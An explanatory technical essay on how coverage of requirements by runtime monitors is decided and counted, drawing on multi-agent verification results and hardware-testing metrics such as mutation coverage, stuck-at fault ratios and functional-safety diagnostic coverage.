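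Algorithms exist if the agents have perfect information, or if they have imperfect information and no memory of past states. For a plain claim that a coalition can reach a goal, each of these cases can settle the harder case, where agents have imperfect information and memory, in only one direction. If the coalition can reach the goal without memory, it can also do so with memory, by using the same strategy. If it can't reach the goal with perfect information, it can't do so with imperfect information either.

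Ferrando and Malvone combine checking in advance with monitoring. Their procedure finds the parts of the model in which the agents have perfect information and verifies pieces of the formula there. A runtime monitor then checks the temporal condition that remains. If both steps succeed, the result applies only to the current run, so later runs may still violate the requirement.

A run in which the agents reach the goal shows that all of them together can reach it, but not that a smaller coalition could, since the agents outside it may have helped by chance. Ferrando and Malvone conclude from a failed run that the agents cannot reach the goal without cooperating. Their definitions support only the weaker conclusion that the goal is not inevitable, because other uncoordinated choices might have reached it.

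This undecidability comes from the limited views of the agents under test, so better sensors for the monitors don't remove it. Giving those agents full information would make the problem decidable but would change the system. More computation may settle a particular case but doesn't guarantee an answer in general. A narrower requirement, such as "no leak occurs in this run", avoids the problem but drops the claim about what the coalition can force.

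### Fixed horizons for neural agents

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) find a similar boundary for agents controlled by neural networks. The agents have memory, see part of an unpredictable environment and must meet requirements about numerical quantities. Linear inequalities, which may differ from case to case, describe both the networks and the environment. An algorithm can always determine whether every run meets a requirement that covers a fixed number of steps, but no algorithm can do so for every system if the requirement uses "always" or "eventually" without a limit on the number of steps.

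Even within a fixed horizon, the answer may depend on how much computation the user can run. Suppose a small network's output must be at most 2 after three steps. A fast method that tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 3 for the three steps, so it returns "Unknown". The exact method also keeps the relations between the quantities and shows that the output is always 0, so the requirement is met, but its search can grow exponentially.

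When there is no fixed horizon, Hosseini and colleagues offer three procedures, each of which may return "Unknown". The first examines runs up to a chosen length and can refute "always" or confirm "eventually". The second looks for a run that returns to an earlier state, including the agents' memory, without having reached the goal. That loop can repeat forever, so it refutes "eventually". The third looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If all the states in the set are safe, the system is always safe.

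The third procedure can prove an "always" requirement that no monitor could confirm by watching. For instance, if a model of the smart home included a lock that keeps the valve shut whenever the tenants sleep, the procedure could prove R1 for every run of the model. The proof would apply to the real house only if the lock there behaved as modeled.

### Pooled coverage without a shared clock

When the monitors share a clock that counts steps, their joint observation is the same as that of one agent who sees every fact that any of them sees. For a finite-state system and a temporal-logic requirement, an algorithm can search for two runs that look the same to this agent, one satisfying the requirement and the other violating it. Pooled coverage is then computable, and Bollig's test can also determine which requirements are monitorable for the team as a whole.

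Without a shared clock, the monitors have only separately ordered logs. Tripakis and Rudie call the pooled condition in this setting joint observability, and it is the one that no algorithm can test in general, given a finite-state description of all possible runs, another of the good runs, and a list of the events each monitor sees. This result applies when runs can be of any length.

If a look-alike pair exists in which one run meets the requirement and the other violates it, a program that checks pairs of runs, shortest first, will eventually find it. If no such pair exists, the search never ends. Suppose a search through all runs of up to 50 steps finds such pairs for three of ten requirements. Pooled coverage is then at most 70 per cent. A longer search can lower that limit but never confirm that coverage reaches it.

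Restricting the claim to runs of at most 50 steps makes it computable, because there are finitely many such runs. Adding a common step counter to the logs also makes it computable, and may make some undecidable requirements decidable, as it did in the smart home. More computing power extends the search but does not make the claim computable.

### Several monitors and one verdict

*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) describes separate monitors that check separate parts of a system and may use one another's results. It defines such an arrangement as monitorable if the monitors can eventually give a verdict for every possible trace. Dividing a requirement can destroy this property. "The alarm sounds infinitely often, and it does not sound infinitely often" is a contradiction, so a monitor for the whole requirement can return "false" immediately.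 If two monitors take one half each, neither ever reaches a verdict. The example is artificial, but it shows that whoever divides a requirement has to test monitorability again for the parts.

Monitors that work alone may also be able to report faults without being able to confirm that there are none. Bollig proves that if a single observer can detect every fault within a fixed delay, it can also confirm, after the same delay, that no fault had occurred. A team in which one member has to know the answer may have one ability without the other. In one of Bollig's systems, a fault produces a signal at the next step that reaches only one of two monitors. That monitor can report the fault, but before any fault occurs, neither monitor can confirm that there has been none, because a signal may have gone to the other. In another system, each fault-free run sends a signal to one monitor and a faulty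 run sends none. One of the monitors can then always confirm a fault-free run, but neither can report a fault. The two monitors could do both in either system if they pooled their observations.

Pooling depends on messages arriving. El-Hokayem and Falcone assume that messages may arrive late or out of order but are never lost, and that all components count the same rounds. Monitors with the same requirement then end up with the same information, and the three verdicts "true", "false" and "?" are enough. If monitors can crash and messages can take any length of time, a monitor can't distinguish a slow monitor from a crashed one. It eventually has to report without waiting any longer, so reports based on different information may conflict. El-Hokayem and Falcone describe earlier work that addresses this by determining which verdict values the monitors need to reach agreement.

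A constructed example shows why the verdicts "met" and "broken" may not be enough. In it, every request must have received a response, and the team's verdict should be right for all the observations its members have contributed. M1 sees a request, M2 sees the response to it, and M3 may see a second request that has no response.

| | M1's information and verdict | M2's information and verdict | Correct verdict |
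|---|---|---|---|
| M3 crashes before it observes anything | First request: broken | First request and response: met | Met |
| M3 informs M1 of the second request, then crashes | Both requests and the response: broken | First request and response: met | Broken |

M1 reports "broken" and M2 reports "met" in both cases, but the correct verdict differs between the cases. A third value, "broken on my own observation only", would distinguish them, because the reader could then give priority to the better-informed monitor. Each further request or response can reverse the verdict again, so longer exchanges may need more values. Waiting helps only if the missing messages are still on their way, and faster computers don't help. The conflict would disappear if one monitor saw both requests and responses, or if the requirement were rewritten so that one monitor could check it alone.

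### Requirements without a settled meaning

Every test described so far needs a requirement that divides histories into those that meet it and those that break it. "The house should not disturb the tenants unnecessarily" does not do this until somebody decides what counts as a disturbance and which disturbances are necessary. Sensors, time and computing cannot settle those questions. Until they are settled, we cannot say whether any monitor is qualified for the requirement, because the qualification test compares situations by whether the requirement holds in them.

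Rewriting the requirement can help, even if it doesn't settle every case. A siren test at three in the morning breaks the rule on any reasonable reading, and a silent night meets it. The company could write one formula for clear breaches and another for clear compliance, and have a person judge the cases in between. Monitors could then decide the clear cases, but the original requirement would remain undecided on some runs.

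A formula translated from a clear sentence may not preserve its meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking the behaviour of language-model agents. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A syntax check misses many of these errors, because a formula can be well formed and still wrong. The figures come from a single planning benchmark, so they don't give an error rate for runtime requirements.

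If a requirement is mistranslated into a formula, a monitor can be fully qualified for that formula while nobody is checking the requirement itself. A coverage count based on formulas would still include the requirement. Comparing the original sentence with the formula on sample runs can expose the mistake. For R4, it shows up on a run in which the tenants go out after the first wash and leave the machine off.

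## Engineering practice: how hardware verification counts coverage

A chip can satisfy every formula its engineers wrote and still do something they didn't want, if no formula rules it out. Chip makers have long tried to measure such gaps because mistakes in silicon are expensive to correct. They check whether the design is correct before manufacture, then test each manufactured chip for defects such as broken wires. Both steps produce percentages called "coverage", but with different denominators.

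### Lines, situations and assertions

Designers describe a circuit in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language, and simulate it before building it. Code coverage is the fraction of the description's statements that ran during simulation. A simulation can reveal an error in a statement only if the statement runs and someone compares the resulting value with the right one, and code coverage measures only whether the statement ran.

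For functional coverage, engineers list situations they want to see, such as a gas leak while the tenants of a house are asleep, and the simulator records which ones occur. This reveals when a test ran every line of code but never produced the combination of conditions that matters. The coverage figure leaves out situations that nobody listed and doesn't show whether the circuit behaved correctly in those that occurred.

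An assertion is a formal statement of what the circuit must do. *Coverage metrics in formal verification*, a documentation page for the verification tool FVM, defines assertion coverage as the percentage of assertions that the tool has proved. If it has proved eight out of ten, assertion coverage is 80 per cent, and deleting the other two raises it to 100 per cent. Even a proved assertion may be worth little. For example, "Whenever there is a leak, the valve closes" is provable if the model of the house never has a leak. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi call this vacuous satisfaction in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* and describe tools that search for it.

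### Changing the design to see whether a property fails

Model checking proves or refutes a property of a finite model and takes account of every reachable state, so counting the states visited would always give 100 per cent. A bug can still escape if it violates none of the properties being checked, as Hoskote, Kam and colleagues point out in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999). They propose a measure of how complete a list of properties is. As Chockler and colleagues describe it, one flips the value of a chosen signal in one state of a correct design and checks the properties again. If some property now fails, the state is covered for that signal.

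Chockler and colleagues add a version in which the signal is fixed at 0 or at 1 throughout the circuit. They apply both versions only to signals that the circuit controls, because the environment determines the inputs.

A two-line circuit for a gas valve shows how this differs from the other measures:

> close = leak or asleep
>
> siren = leak

Its designers prove two properties:

> P1: If there is a leak, the valve closes.
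>
> P2: If the tenants are asleep, the valve closes.

A simulation of all four combinations of "leak" and "asleep" runs both lines, so code coverage is 100 per cent. If those four combinations are the listed situations, functional coverage is also 100 per cent. Both properties hold, so assertion coverage is 100 per cent. If a fault keeps the siren silent, both lines still run, all four situations still occur, and both properties are still provable.

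Fixing each output at 0 and at 1 gives four altered circuits, which engineers call mutants:

| Change to the circuit | P1 | P2 | Does a property fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve never closes | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| The valve is always closed | Holds | Holds | No |
| The siren never sounds | Holds | Holds | No |
| The siren always sounds | Holds | Holds | No |

Mutation coverage is therefore 1 of 4. Neither property mentions the siren, so siren faults go unnoticed. Both properties mention the valve, but they only require it to close in certain cases, so a house whose gas is permanently off satisfies them. Adding "the valve closes only if there is a leak or the tenants are asleep" and "the siren sounds exactly when there is a leak" raises the score to 4 of 4.

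The state-by-state version gives a different figure for the original two properties. Under a definition that Chockler and colleagues attribute to Hoskote and colleagues, a state is covered if flipping at least one observable signal there makes a property fail. If each combination of inputs counts as a state, flipping "close" breaks a property in the three states where the valve should be closed, while flipping "siren" never breaks one. Coverage is then 3 of 4 states, although neither property checks the siren. A mutation score therefore means little without the list of changes tested.

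The wording of a property can also affect its measured coverage. Chockler and colleagues object that the fast algorithm of Hoskote and colleagues computes a somewhat different set of states from the one in the definition, and that it can give two equivalent formulas different coverage. The algorithm can even count some states as covered by a formula that is true of every circuit.

Low mutation coverage can mean that the list of properties is incomplete or that the circuit contains redundant parts. If either of two wires can close the valve, disabling just one violates no property, so both count as uncovered even if the designers wanted a backup. Coverage of 100 per cent is also not always worth pursuing. The four properties that achieve it for the valve circuit amount to a second copy of the design. Chockler and colleagues reject an earlier, stricter criterion partly because they want a specification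 to be much more abstract than the circuit it describes.

### Stuck-at faults

A manufactured chip can be defective even if its design is correct. A production test applies patterns of 0s and 1s to the chip's input pins and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Engineers simulate defects to find out how well the patterns detect them. They usually model a defect as a stuck-at fault, in which one line in the circuit stays permanently at 0 or 1. *Fault Simulation*, a textbook chapter on chip testing, describes how a simulator inserts one fault at a time, runs the test program, and records a detection if an output differs from that of the fault-free circuit.

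Some stuck-at faults make no difference to any output. The chapter's example is a circuit that computes "(A and B) or not B". Suppose the B input of its AND gate sticks at 1. The gate then passes on A alone, and the circuit computes "A or not B":

| A | B | Good circuit | Faulty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs agree in every row, so no input pattern can reveal the fault. Engineers call such a fault redundant, and therefore untestable. The usual reason for leaving these faults out of the coverage denominator is that the chip still works correctly. That reason doesn't apply to an unobservable requirement, because violating it may do real harm.

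A redundant fault can still keep a test from detecting another fault. Suppose the line that carries "not B" is stuck at 0. The pattern A = 1, B = 0 normally reveals this, because the output changes from 1 to 0. If the AND gate's B input is also stuck at 1, the output stays at 1, and only the pattern A = 0, B = 0 reveals the problem.

### Three ratios and their names

A beginner posting as vishhh11 on an electronics forum shared a tool's report on 8,342,018 stuck-at faults and asked how to raise the coverage. The tool, which generates test patterns automatically (ATPG), had sorted the faults as follows:

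| Category | Faults |
|---|---|
| Detected | 7,949,078 |
| Possibly detected | 3,174 |
| Undetectable | 98,363 |
| "ATPG untestable" | 264,100 |
| Not detected | 27,303 |

Three ratios are in common use. Counting only definite detections, they come out like this:

| Ratio | Common name | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected / all | Fault coverage | 7,949,078 / 8,342,018 | 95.29% |
| Detected / (all − undetectable) | Test coverage | 7,949,078 / 8,243,655 | 96.43% |
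| (Detected + undetectable) / all | ATPG effectiveness | 8,047,441 / 8,342,018 | 96.47% |

Fault coverage is the share of all modeled faults that the test patterns detect, and test coverage is the share of detectable faults that they detect. ATPG effectiveness is the share of all modeled faults for which the software has either found a test or shown that none exists. If 90 of 100 faults were proven undetectable and the patterns detected the other ten, fault coverage would be 10 per cent and the other two ratios would be 100 per cent.

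ATPG effectiveness depends on which faults count as untestable. Electronic Design's *Debugging low test coverage situations* explains that "ATPG untestable" faults would make the chip malfunction, but the tool can't produce a pattern that detects them. A common cause is a signal that engineers have to hold constant during the test. If the 264,100 faults in this category also counted as settled, ATPG effectiveness would rise from 96.47 to 99.63 per cent.

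The report that vishhh11 posted gives a fault coverage of 95.31 per cent and a test coverage of 96.45 per cent, both slightly higher than the table's figures. The two sets of figures match if each "possibly detected" fault counts as half a detection. A fault is possibly detected when the good circuit's output is known but the simulator can't determine the faulty circuit's, so a real tester may or may not notice a difference.

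Sources don't even agree on what to call the ratio that excludes untestable faults. Electronic Design calls it "test coverage", *Fault Simulation* calls it "fault coverage", and a university laboratory's page, *An Example of Usage of the Deterministic ATPG*, calls it "fault efficiency". Abramovici (1993), in *Dos and Don´ts in computing fault coverage*, complained that a figure customers write into their requirements should have one accepted meaning. The engineering association IEEE (2018) later published a standard for counting, classifying and reporting stuck-at faults. Without common rules, coverage figures can't be combined across a large chip's modules, which come from different teams and may be tested with patterns from different tools.

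Counting equivalent faults separately also changes the result. A two-input AND gate has six stuck-at faults, two on each input and two on the output. If either input or the output sticks at 0, the output is always 0, so no test can tell these three faults apart. Setting both inputs to 1 detects only those three. Coverage is then 3 of 6 if every fault counts, but 1 of 4 if indistinguishable faults count once. The percentage depends on how somebody divided up the items, as it does with the list of requirements for a goal.

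### Documenting exclusions

An engineer can raise test coverage without improving the test, by declaring more faults irrelevant. Electronic Design describes a chip with 395,480 faults and test coverage of 83.67 per cent. The test checked for faults at full speed, but 21,242 of the faults lay on "false paths", which the chip never uses at that speed. Removing them from the count raised coverage to 88.46 per cent, although the test patterns detected the same faults as before. Some test engineers think such faults should not lower the score and others disagree, so the tool prints both figures side by side.

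The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-883K* (2017) has stricter rules for military microcircuits. It excludes undetectable faults from fault coverage, but the manufacturer must explain in the report, for each such fault, why no sequence of patterns could reveal it. A fault without such an explanation counts as detectable. Under this rule, the 98,363 undetectable faults in the forum report would be counted in the denominator until someone justified excluding them.

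The other rules also prevent manufacturers from claiming too much:

- A possible detection doesn't count, however often it occurs, unless the manufacturer shows that the real tester would see a definite difference.
- Rounding is always downward. If the test detects 9,499 of 10,000 faults, the manufacturer may report 94.99 or 94 per cent, but not 95.
- The simulation may not credit the test with seeing an output at a moment when the real tester doesn't look, or a state that the tester can't sense.
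- Equivalent faults count once.

Some blocks, such as memories, don't fit the stuck-at model. The Department of Defense lets manufacturers use an established test with known effectiveness for such a block, but only if they show that the chip's test applies it and that the block's critical outputs reach the pins. Otherwise the block's coverage counts as 0 per cent. The chip's coverage is the average of its blocks' coverage, weighted by their share of the transistors. If logic with 60 per cent of the transistors has 99 per cent coverage, and a memory with the other 40 per cent hasn't been shown to meet these conditions, the chip's coverage is 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 0 = 59.4 per cent.

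When simulating every fault would take too long, the manufacturer may simulate a random sample but must lower the reported coverage to allow for sampling uncertainty. With 290 sampled faults, it subtracts five percentage points from the share detected, and with 6,860, one point. The report must then give coverage as "no less than" the resulting figure, with 95 per cent confidence. The Department of Defense prescribes the full wording of this statement, which also identifies the fault model and the denominator.

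Design teams treat gaps in code and functional coverage similarly. If a line of code handles a mode that this version of the chip can't enter, they may waive it, which means removing it from the count with a recorded reason and a reviewer's approval. The reason can go out of date. If a later version can enter the mode, the waiver hides a line that now needs testing.

### Weighing faults by how often they occur

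Most of these ratios weight a very rare fault the same as a common one. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with dangerous malfunctions, weights failures by their rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines diagnostic coverage as the rate of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures.

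Suppose a device can fail dangerously in ten ways. Its diagnostics detect nine of them, each of which occurs once per billion hours, and miss the tenth, which occurs 91 times per billion hours. The diagnostics detect 90 per cent of the kinds of failure, but diagnostic coverage weights each kind by how often it occurs, so it is 9 / 100, or 9 per cent. IEC 61508 classes diagnostic coverage as low from 60 per cent, medium from 90 per cent and high from 99 per cent.

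ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses two figures. The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can cause danger on their own because no safety mechanism catches them:

> Single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of uncaught faults that cause danger alone) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware)

A latent fault does nothing by itself and stays unnoticed. It becomes dangerous when a second fault occurs. The latent fault metric leaves out the faults that the first metric has already penalised:

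> Latent fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware, minus those that cause danger alone)

The targets depend on how much harm a malfunction could do, from level A, which has no target for either metric, to level D:

| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% |
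| D | At least 99% | At least 90% |

Suppose a gas valve has a main controller and a backup. If the backup fails, the main controller still closes the valve during a leak, so the owners don't notice the failure and believe they still have two working controllers. If the main controller later fails too, the valve stays open and the next leak continues.

Adding such faults to those that cause danger immediately would exaggerate the risk from the backup, whose failure matters only if the main controller also fails. But ignoring them would treat the backup as working when it may have failed years ago. Suppose the safety-related parts have a total of 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 10 are uncaught faults that cause danger on their own and 200 are latent. The single-point fault metric is 99 per cent, which meets the target for level D. The latent fault metric is 1 − 200/990, or about 80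 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent that level D requires. Regular self-tests of the backup would raise the latent fault metric, because a fault that a test reveals soon enough is no longer latent.

These measures need failure rates, which engineers take from handbooks or field records. The results are only as accurate as those rates, and design mistakes don't have a failure rate the way parts that wear out do.

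### Whether higher coverage finds more bugs

For manufacturing tests, there is some evidence that it does. *Fault Simulation* gives the results of what it calls a typical experiment:

| Stuck-at fault coverage | Average share of defective chips |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent coverage cuts the share of defective chips by a factor of 30. According to the chapter, such results are the only justification for the stuck-at model, though a good one, and engineers don't quite know why the model works so well. Real defects include short circuits and other faults that don't hold a single line at 0 or 1, so Abramovici considers high stuck-at coverage necessary but not sufficient for catching defects. The table gives no details of the chips or their number, so its figures can't be applied to another factory, let alone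 another kind of system.

The evidence for code coverage comes mostly from software and is weaker. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs, the largest of which had 724,000 lines. They measured how much code each set ran and how many artificial bugs it detected. Larger sets do better on both measures, but among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of code coverage predicted bug detection no better than simple ones. They recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program but not as a quality target.

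Their result depends on artificial bugs, called mutants, being a fair substitute for real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested this on 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five programs. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even after allowing for code coverage. For 73 per cent of the real bugs, tests that exposed the bug also detected additional mutants, so mutants are a reasonable but incomplete substitute.

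These studies suggest that coverage predicts more when it counts faults that a test would detect than when it counts lines that ran. The valve circuit result is consistent with this, since every line ran but only one mutant in four broke a property. The studies differ too much in their subjects and methods to show how much more it predicts.

### The traceability matrix

None of these measures starts from the requirement set itself. Engineers keep track of it with a traceability matrix, a table with a row for each requirement and a column for each check. A mark shows that the check is meant to verify the requirement. For the valve circuit with its original two properties, the matrix looks like this:

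| Requirement | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| The valve closes if there is a leak | ✓ | |
| The valve closes if the tenants are asleep | | ✓ |
| The valve is open at all other times | | |
| The siren sounds exactly when there is a leak | | |

The two empty rows are requirements that nobody has arranged to check. A row with several marks is a requirement with more than one check, and an empty column is a check that isn't tied to any listed requirement. That check may be superfluous, or somebody may have forgotten to write down the requirement it was meant for.

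An empty row can mean either that nobody assigned the requirement to a monitor that could decide it, or that no monitor sees enough to decide it. Assigning a monitor solves only the first problem. A mark records an intention, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor can decide the requirement. In the smart home, every row would have a mark, although no monitor could decide any of the requirements alone.

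The matrix and mutation coverage find partly different gaps. The matrix shows that nobody checks the siren, but only if somebody listed the siren as a requirement. Mutation coverage reveals the same gap without such a list, because the siren is part of the circuit and changing it breaks no property. If the house should have a smoke detector but neither the requirements nor the circuit includes one, both methods miss the gap.

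## Counting undecidable, unassigned and redundantly covered requirements

A coverage count has to combine the traceability matrix, which records assignments, with the qualification test. There is no standard way to do this, so the classes and percentages below are built from published definitions, mainly those of Amornbunchornvej, Huang and Bollig, none of whom proposes the whole count.

The nearest published ratio comes from computer security. Thakore, Weaver and Sanders (2014), in *A Quantitative Methodology for Security Monitor Deployment*, define coverage as the fraction of important events that a set of monitors makes detectable. An event is an attack, or an action that may be a sign of one. Analysts detect events from indicators, which are facts that each come from a single monitor's data. An event is detectable if the monitors together can supply at least one set of indicators sufficient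 to detect it. This is close to pooled coverage, with events in place of requirements. Thakore and colleagues assume that the analyst never misses an event once the indicators are available, so their ratio doesn't depend on whether anyone is assigned to look.

### Sorting the requirements

Five questions place every requirement in one class. They have to be asked in this order, stopping as soon as an answer gives a class:

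1. Do the combined observations of all the monitors fix whether the requirement is met? If not, it is unobservable.
2. Whatever the team has seen so far, could some further finite observation settle the requirement, and can an algorithm work out the verdict? If not, it is unmonitorable or uncomputable.
3. Is any single monitor qualified for it? If not, it is split.
4. Does any qualified monitor have the task of checking it? If not, it is unassigned.
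5. How many qualified monitors have that task? With one, the requirement is singly covered. With two or more, it is redundantly covered.

The order matters because a requirement can fit several descriptions. Suppose a house alarm has two test buttons, each seen by a different monitor, and someone must test the alarm infinitely often. No single monitor is qualified for this requirement, and it is also unmonitorable. The order puts it with the unmonitorable requirements because sharing data wouldn't produce a verdict. Below, a requirement is "undecidable" if it fails question 1 or 2.

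Assigning a requirement to an unqualified monitor doesn't count as covering it. All six requirements in the smart home have a monitor assigned, but they are all split, so none is covered. A requirement whose meaning is unsettled can't be classified and belongs on a separate list until someone rewrites it.

The scheme is too strict when it counts the parcel depot's rule about seals as split, because the cameras' separate verdicts are enough to decide it. Where a team already combines its monitors' verdicts in this way, the count understates coverage unless it lists such requirements separately.

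### One team, five percentages

The following team is invented. It has 20 requirements:

| Class | Requirements | Assignments to qualified monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Unobservable | 2 | 0 |
| Unmonitorable | 1 | 0 |
| Split | 3 | 0 |
| Unassigned | 2 | 0 |
| Singly covered | 7 | 7 |
| Redundantly covered, by three monitors each | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 22 |

At least five percentages could describe its coverage:

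| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that a qualified monitor has the task of checking | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| The same, with undecidable requirements removed from the total | 12 / 17 | 71% |
| Requirements with a qualified monitor, assigned or not | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Requirements the team could decide by pooling its observations | 17 / 20 | 85% |
| Requirements "accounted for", meaning assigned or known to be undecidable | 15 / 20 | 75% |

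A claim of "about 70 per cent" could refer to the 12 of 17 requirements that some monitor is checking, or to the 14 of 20 that some monitor could check.

The 70 and 85 per cent figures are individual and pooled coverage, except that the table does not count the unmonitorable requirement as covered, because the operators need verdicts while the system is running. Both measures refer to complete histories, which are enough to decide that requirement. Counting it would raise pooled coverage to 18 of 20, and individual coverage to 15 of 20 if one monitor observes everything the requirement refers to.

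Counting assignments instead of requirements gives 22 out of 20, or 110 per cent, even though eight of the 20 requirements have no qualified monitor assigned. Removing two of the three monitors from each redundantly covered requirement would reduce the assignments to 12 but leave the share of requirements covered at 60 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure also does not show how much coverage depends on one monitor. If a single monitor checks four of the seven singly covered requirements, its failure reduces coverage to 8 of 20, or 40 per cent. If a monitor that checks only redundantly covered requirements fails, coverage stays at 60 per cent.

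### Whether to leave out what cannot be decided

The figure of 12 out of 17 is modelled on test coverage for chips, which excludes undetectable faults because the chip works despite them. That reason doesn't justify excluding an undecidable requirement, because the system can still violate it, as when Huang's telecoms agent restores a line whose contract has ended without any record of it.

The closer equivalent in chip testing is the "ATPG untestable" fault, which does make the chip malfunction. Test coverage includes these faults in the denominator, which lowers the score. The hardware convention, applied consistently, therefore supports a score of 12 out of 20.

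Even for chips, the argument that undetectable faults are harmless has limits. Electronic Design reports an opposing view that any defect matters because it is evidence of a manufacturing problem. The argument also covers only single faults. Kalla, in *Lecture Slides for ATPG*, points out that faults in redundant parts of a circuit can become detectable in combination. For example, if either of two wires can close a valve, breaking one changes nothing, but breaking both leaves the valve open. Kalla also argues for frequent testing because one fault can mask another.

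There is still a case for 12 out of 17. The person who assigns the monitors can't do anything about a requirement that no monitor could decide, and 71 per cent measures how well that person has done with the rest. The trouble is that the figure can improve when the monitoring gets worse. Suppose somebody removes a sensor on which only the two unassigned requirements depend, so that both become unobservable:

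| Percentage | Before | After removing the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned, out of all requirements | 12 / 20 = 60% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Assigned, out of decidable requirements | 12 / 17 = 71% | 12 / 15 = 80% |
| With a qualified monitor | 14 / 20 = 70% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Decidable by pooling | 17 / 20 = 85% | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Accounted for | 15 / 20 = 75% | 17 / 20 = 85% |

The team has only lost information, yet two of the five figures have risen by about ten points. This matters if a contract sets a minimum. Many chip companies demand at least 99 per cent coverage of stuck-at faults, according to Electronic Design. If a contract similarly demanded coverage of 75 per cent of decidable requirements, removing the sensor would help the team meet it.

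The "accounted for" figure corresponds to ATPG effectiveness. A project manager can use it to see how far the analysis has got, because the five requirements it omits are the ones that someone could still cover by assigning a monitor or connecting two monitors. It is misleading as a description of safety, since nobody is checking three of the 15 requirements it includes, and a team that could decide nothing would score 100 per cent.

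Individual coverage shows what the operators could achieve just by reassigning work, if the monitors have time for it. Pooled coverage shows what they could achieve if the monitors also shared everything they saw. Both help with planning, but neither shows whether anyone is checking the requirements.

Using all 20 requirements has drawbacks too. It gives the same score to a team that has neglected an easy check and a team that faces an impossible one. It also gives people who are judged by the score a reason to delete impossible requirements from the list, which raises the score from 12 out of 20 to 12 out of 17 without an announced change of formula. The figure is only trustworthy if somebody finalizes the list before the count and records later deletions. If so, 12 out of 20 seems the best single figure, because reclassifying a requirement that nobody checks can't raise it. Publishing the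 six class totals alongside it lets readers calculate the other four figures.

### Weighting by harm

All these percentages give a requirement about gas leaks the same weight as one about badly timed washes. Weighting each requirement by the harm its violation would cause avoids this, much as functional safety engineers weight failures by their rates.

The weights can dominate the result. Suppose one of the 20 requirements has a weight of 81 and the other 19 have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 100. If the heavy requirement is among the 12 that a qualified monitor checks, weighted coverage is 81 + 11, or 92 per cent. If it is one of the unobservable requirements, weighted coverage is 12 per cent. Unweighted coverage is 60 per cent in both cases, which is a strong argument for weighting, because the team in the second case should worry its owners much more.

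The argument against weighting is that somebody has to choose the number 81. A failure rate can come from field records, but comparing the harm of a privacy breach with that of a gas leak is partly a value judgement. The likelihood of a violation also matters, and it may be unknown for a new system. A team under pressure can also raise its score by assigning low weights to whatever it can't check.

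A simpler alternative is to list the requirements whose violation would be intolerable, with the class of each. Readers learn more from "one of the four critical requirements is unobservable" than from a weighted average, and it needs no weighting beyond deciding which requirements are critical.

### Requirements that a monitor only partly covers

The classes allow no partial credit, so a monitor that would miss one kind of violation is unqualified. Security teams, by contrast, often mark something as covered if they have any rule for it. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and colour each technique green on a chart if a detection rule carries its label.

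Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, objects that two organisations can both mark a technique green but differ greatly in their ability to detect it. An attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use the PowerShell scripting tool, edit the Registry, type a command or supply an XML file. A rule that looks for the typed command may miss an attacker who edits the Registry. Feffer's team at MITRE therefore lists the ways to carry out each technique, which it calls implementations, and counts how many the rules detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2 out of 8.

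The same could happen with one of the seven singly covered requirements in the invented team. If its monitor detected only two of eight kinds of violation, the strict count would fall to 11 of 20, or 55 per cent. Giving the requirement a quarter of a point would raise the total to 11.25 of 20, or 56 per cent. Fractions like this preserve some information about partial monitors, but they can make many weak checks look like a few complete ones, because four requirements with a quarter of a point each add as much to the total as one that a monitor can always decide.

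The eight are also only the implementations found so far. If researchers discover two more and the rules miss both, coverage drops from 25 to 20 per cent even though the rules haven't changed. Feffer adds two measures of quality that the fraction leaves out, namely how hard a signal is for an attacker to avoid and how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity.

Thakore and colleagues leave a similar choice to the person who writes the list of events. A flood of fake connection requests can be listed as one event for each server it might hit, or as a single event for the whole system. If monitors can detect the attack on nine of ten servers, the first list gives coverage of 9 out of 10. The second gives 0 out of 1, because the monitors can't guarantee detection on every server.

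### Assigning monitors with limited time

The two requirements may be unassigned because of an oversight or because the monitors qualified to check them have no time left. To find out which, one can link each requirement to every monitor qualified to check it, note how many requirements each monitor can check, and choose one link for as many requirements as possible without exceeding any monitor's limit. This is a matching problem with capacities, which standard algorithms solve quickly even for large teams.

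Assigning monitors one at a time, without looking ahead, can leave a requirement unassigned even when a full assignment exists. Suppose monitor A is qualified for requirements 1 and 2, monitor B is qualified only for requirement 1, and each has time for one. Giving requirement 1 to A leaves no monitor for requirement 2. Giving requirement 2 to A and requirement 1 to B covers both.

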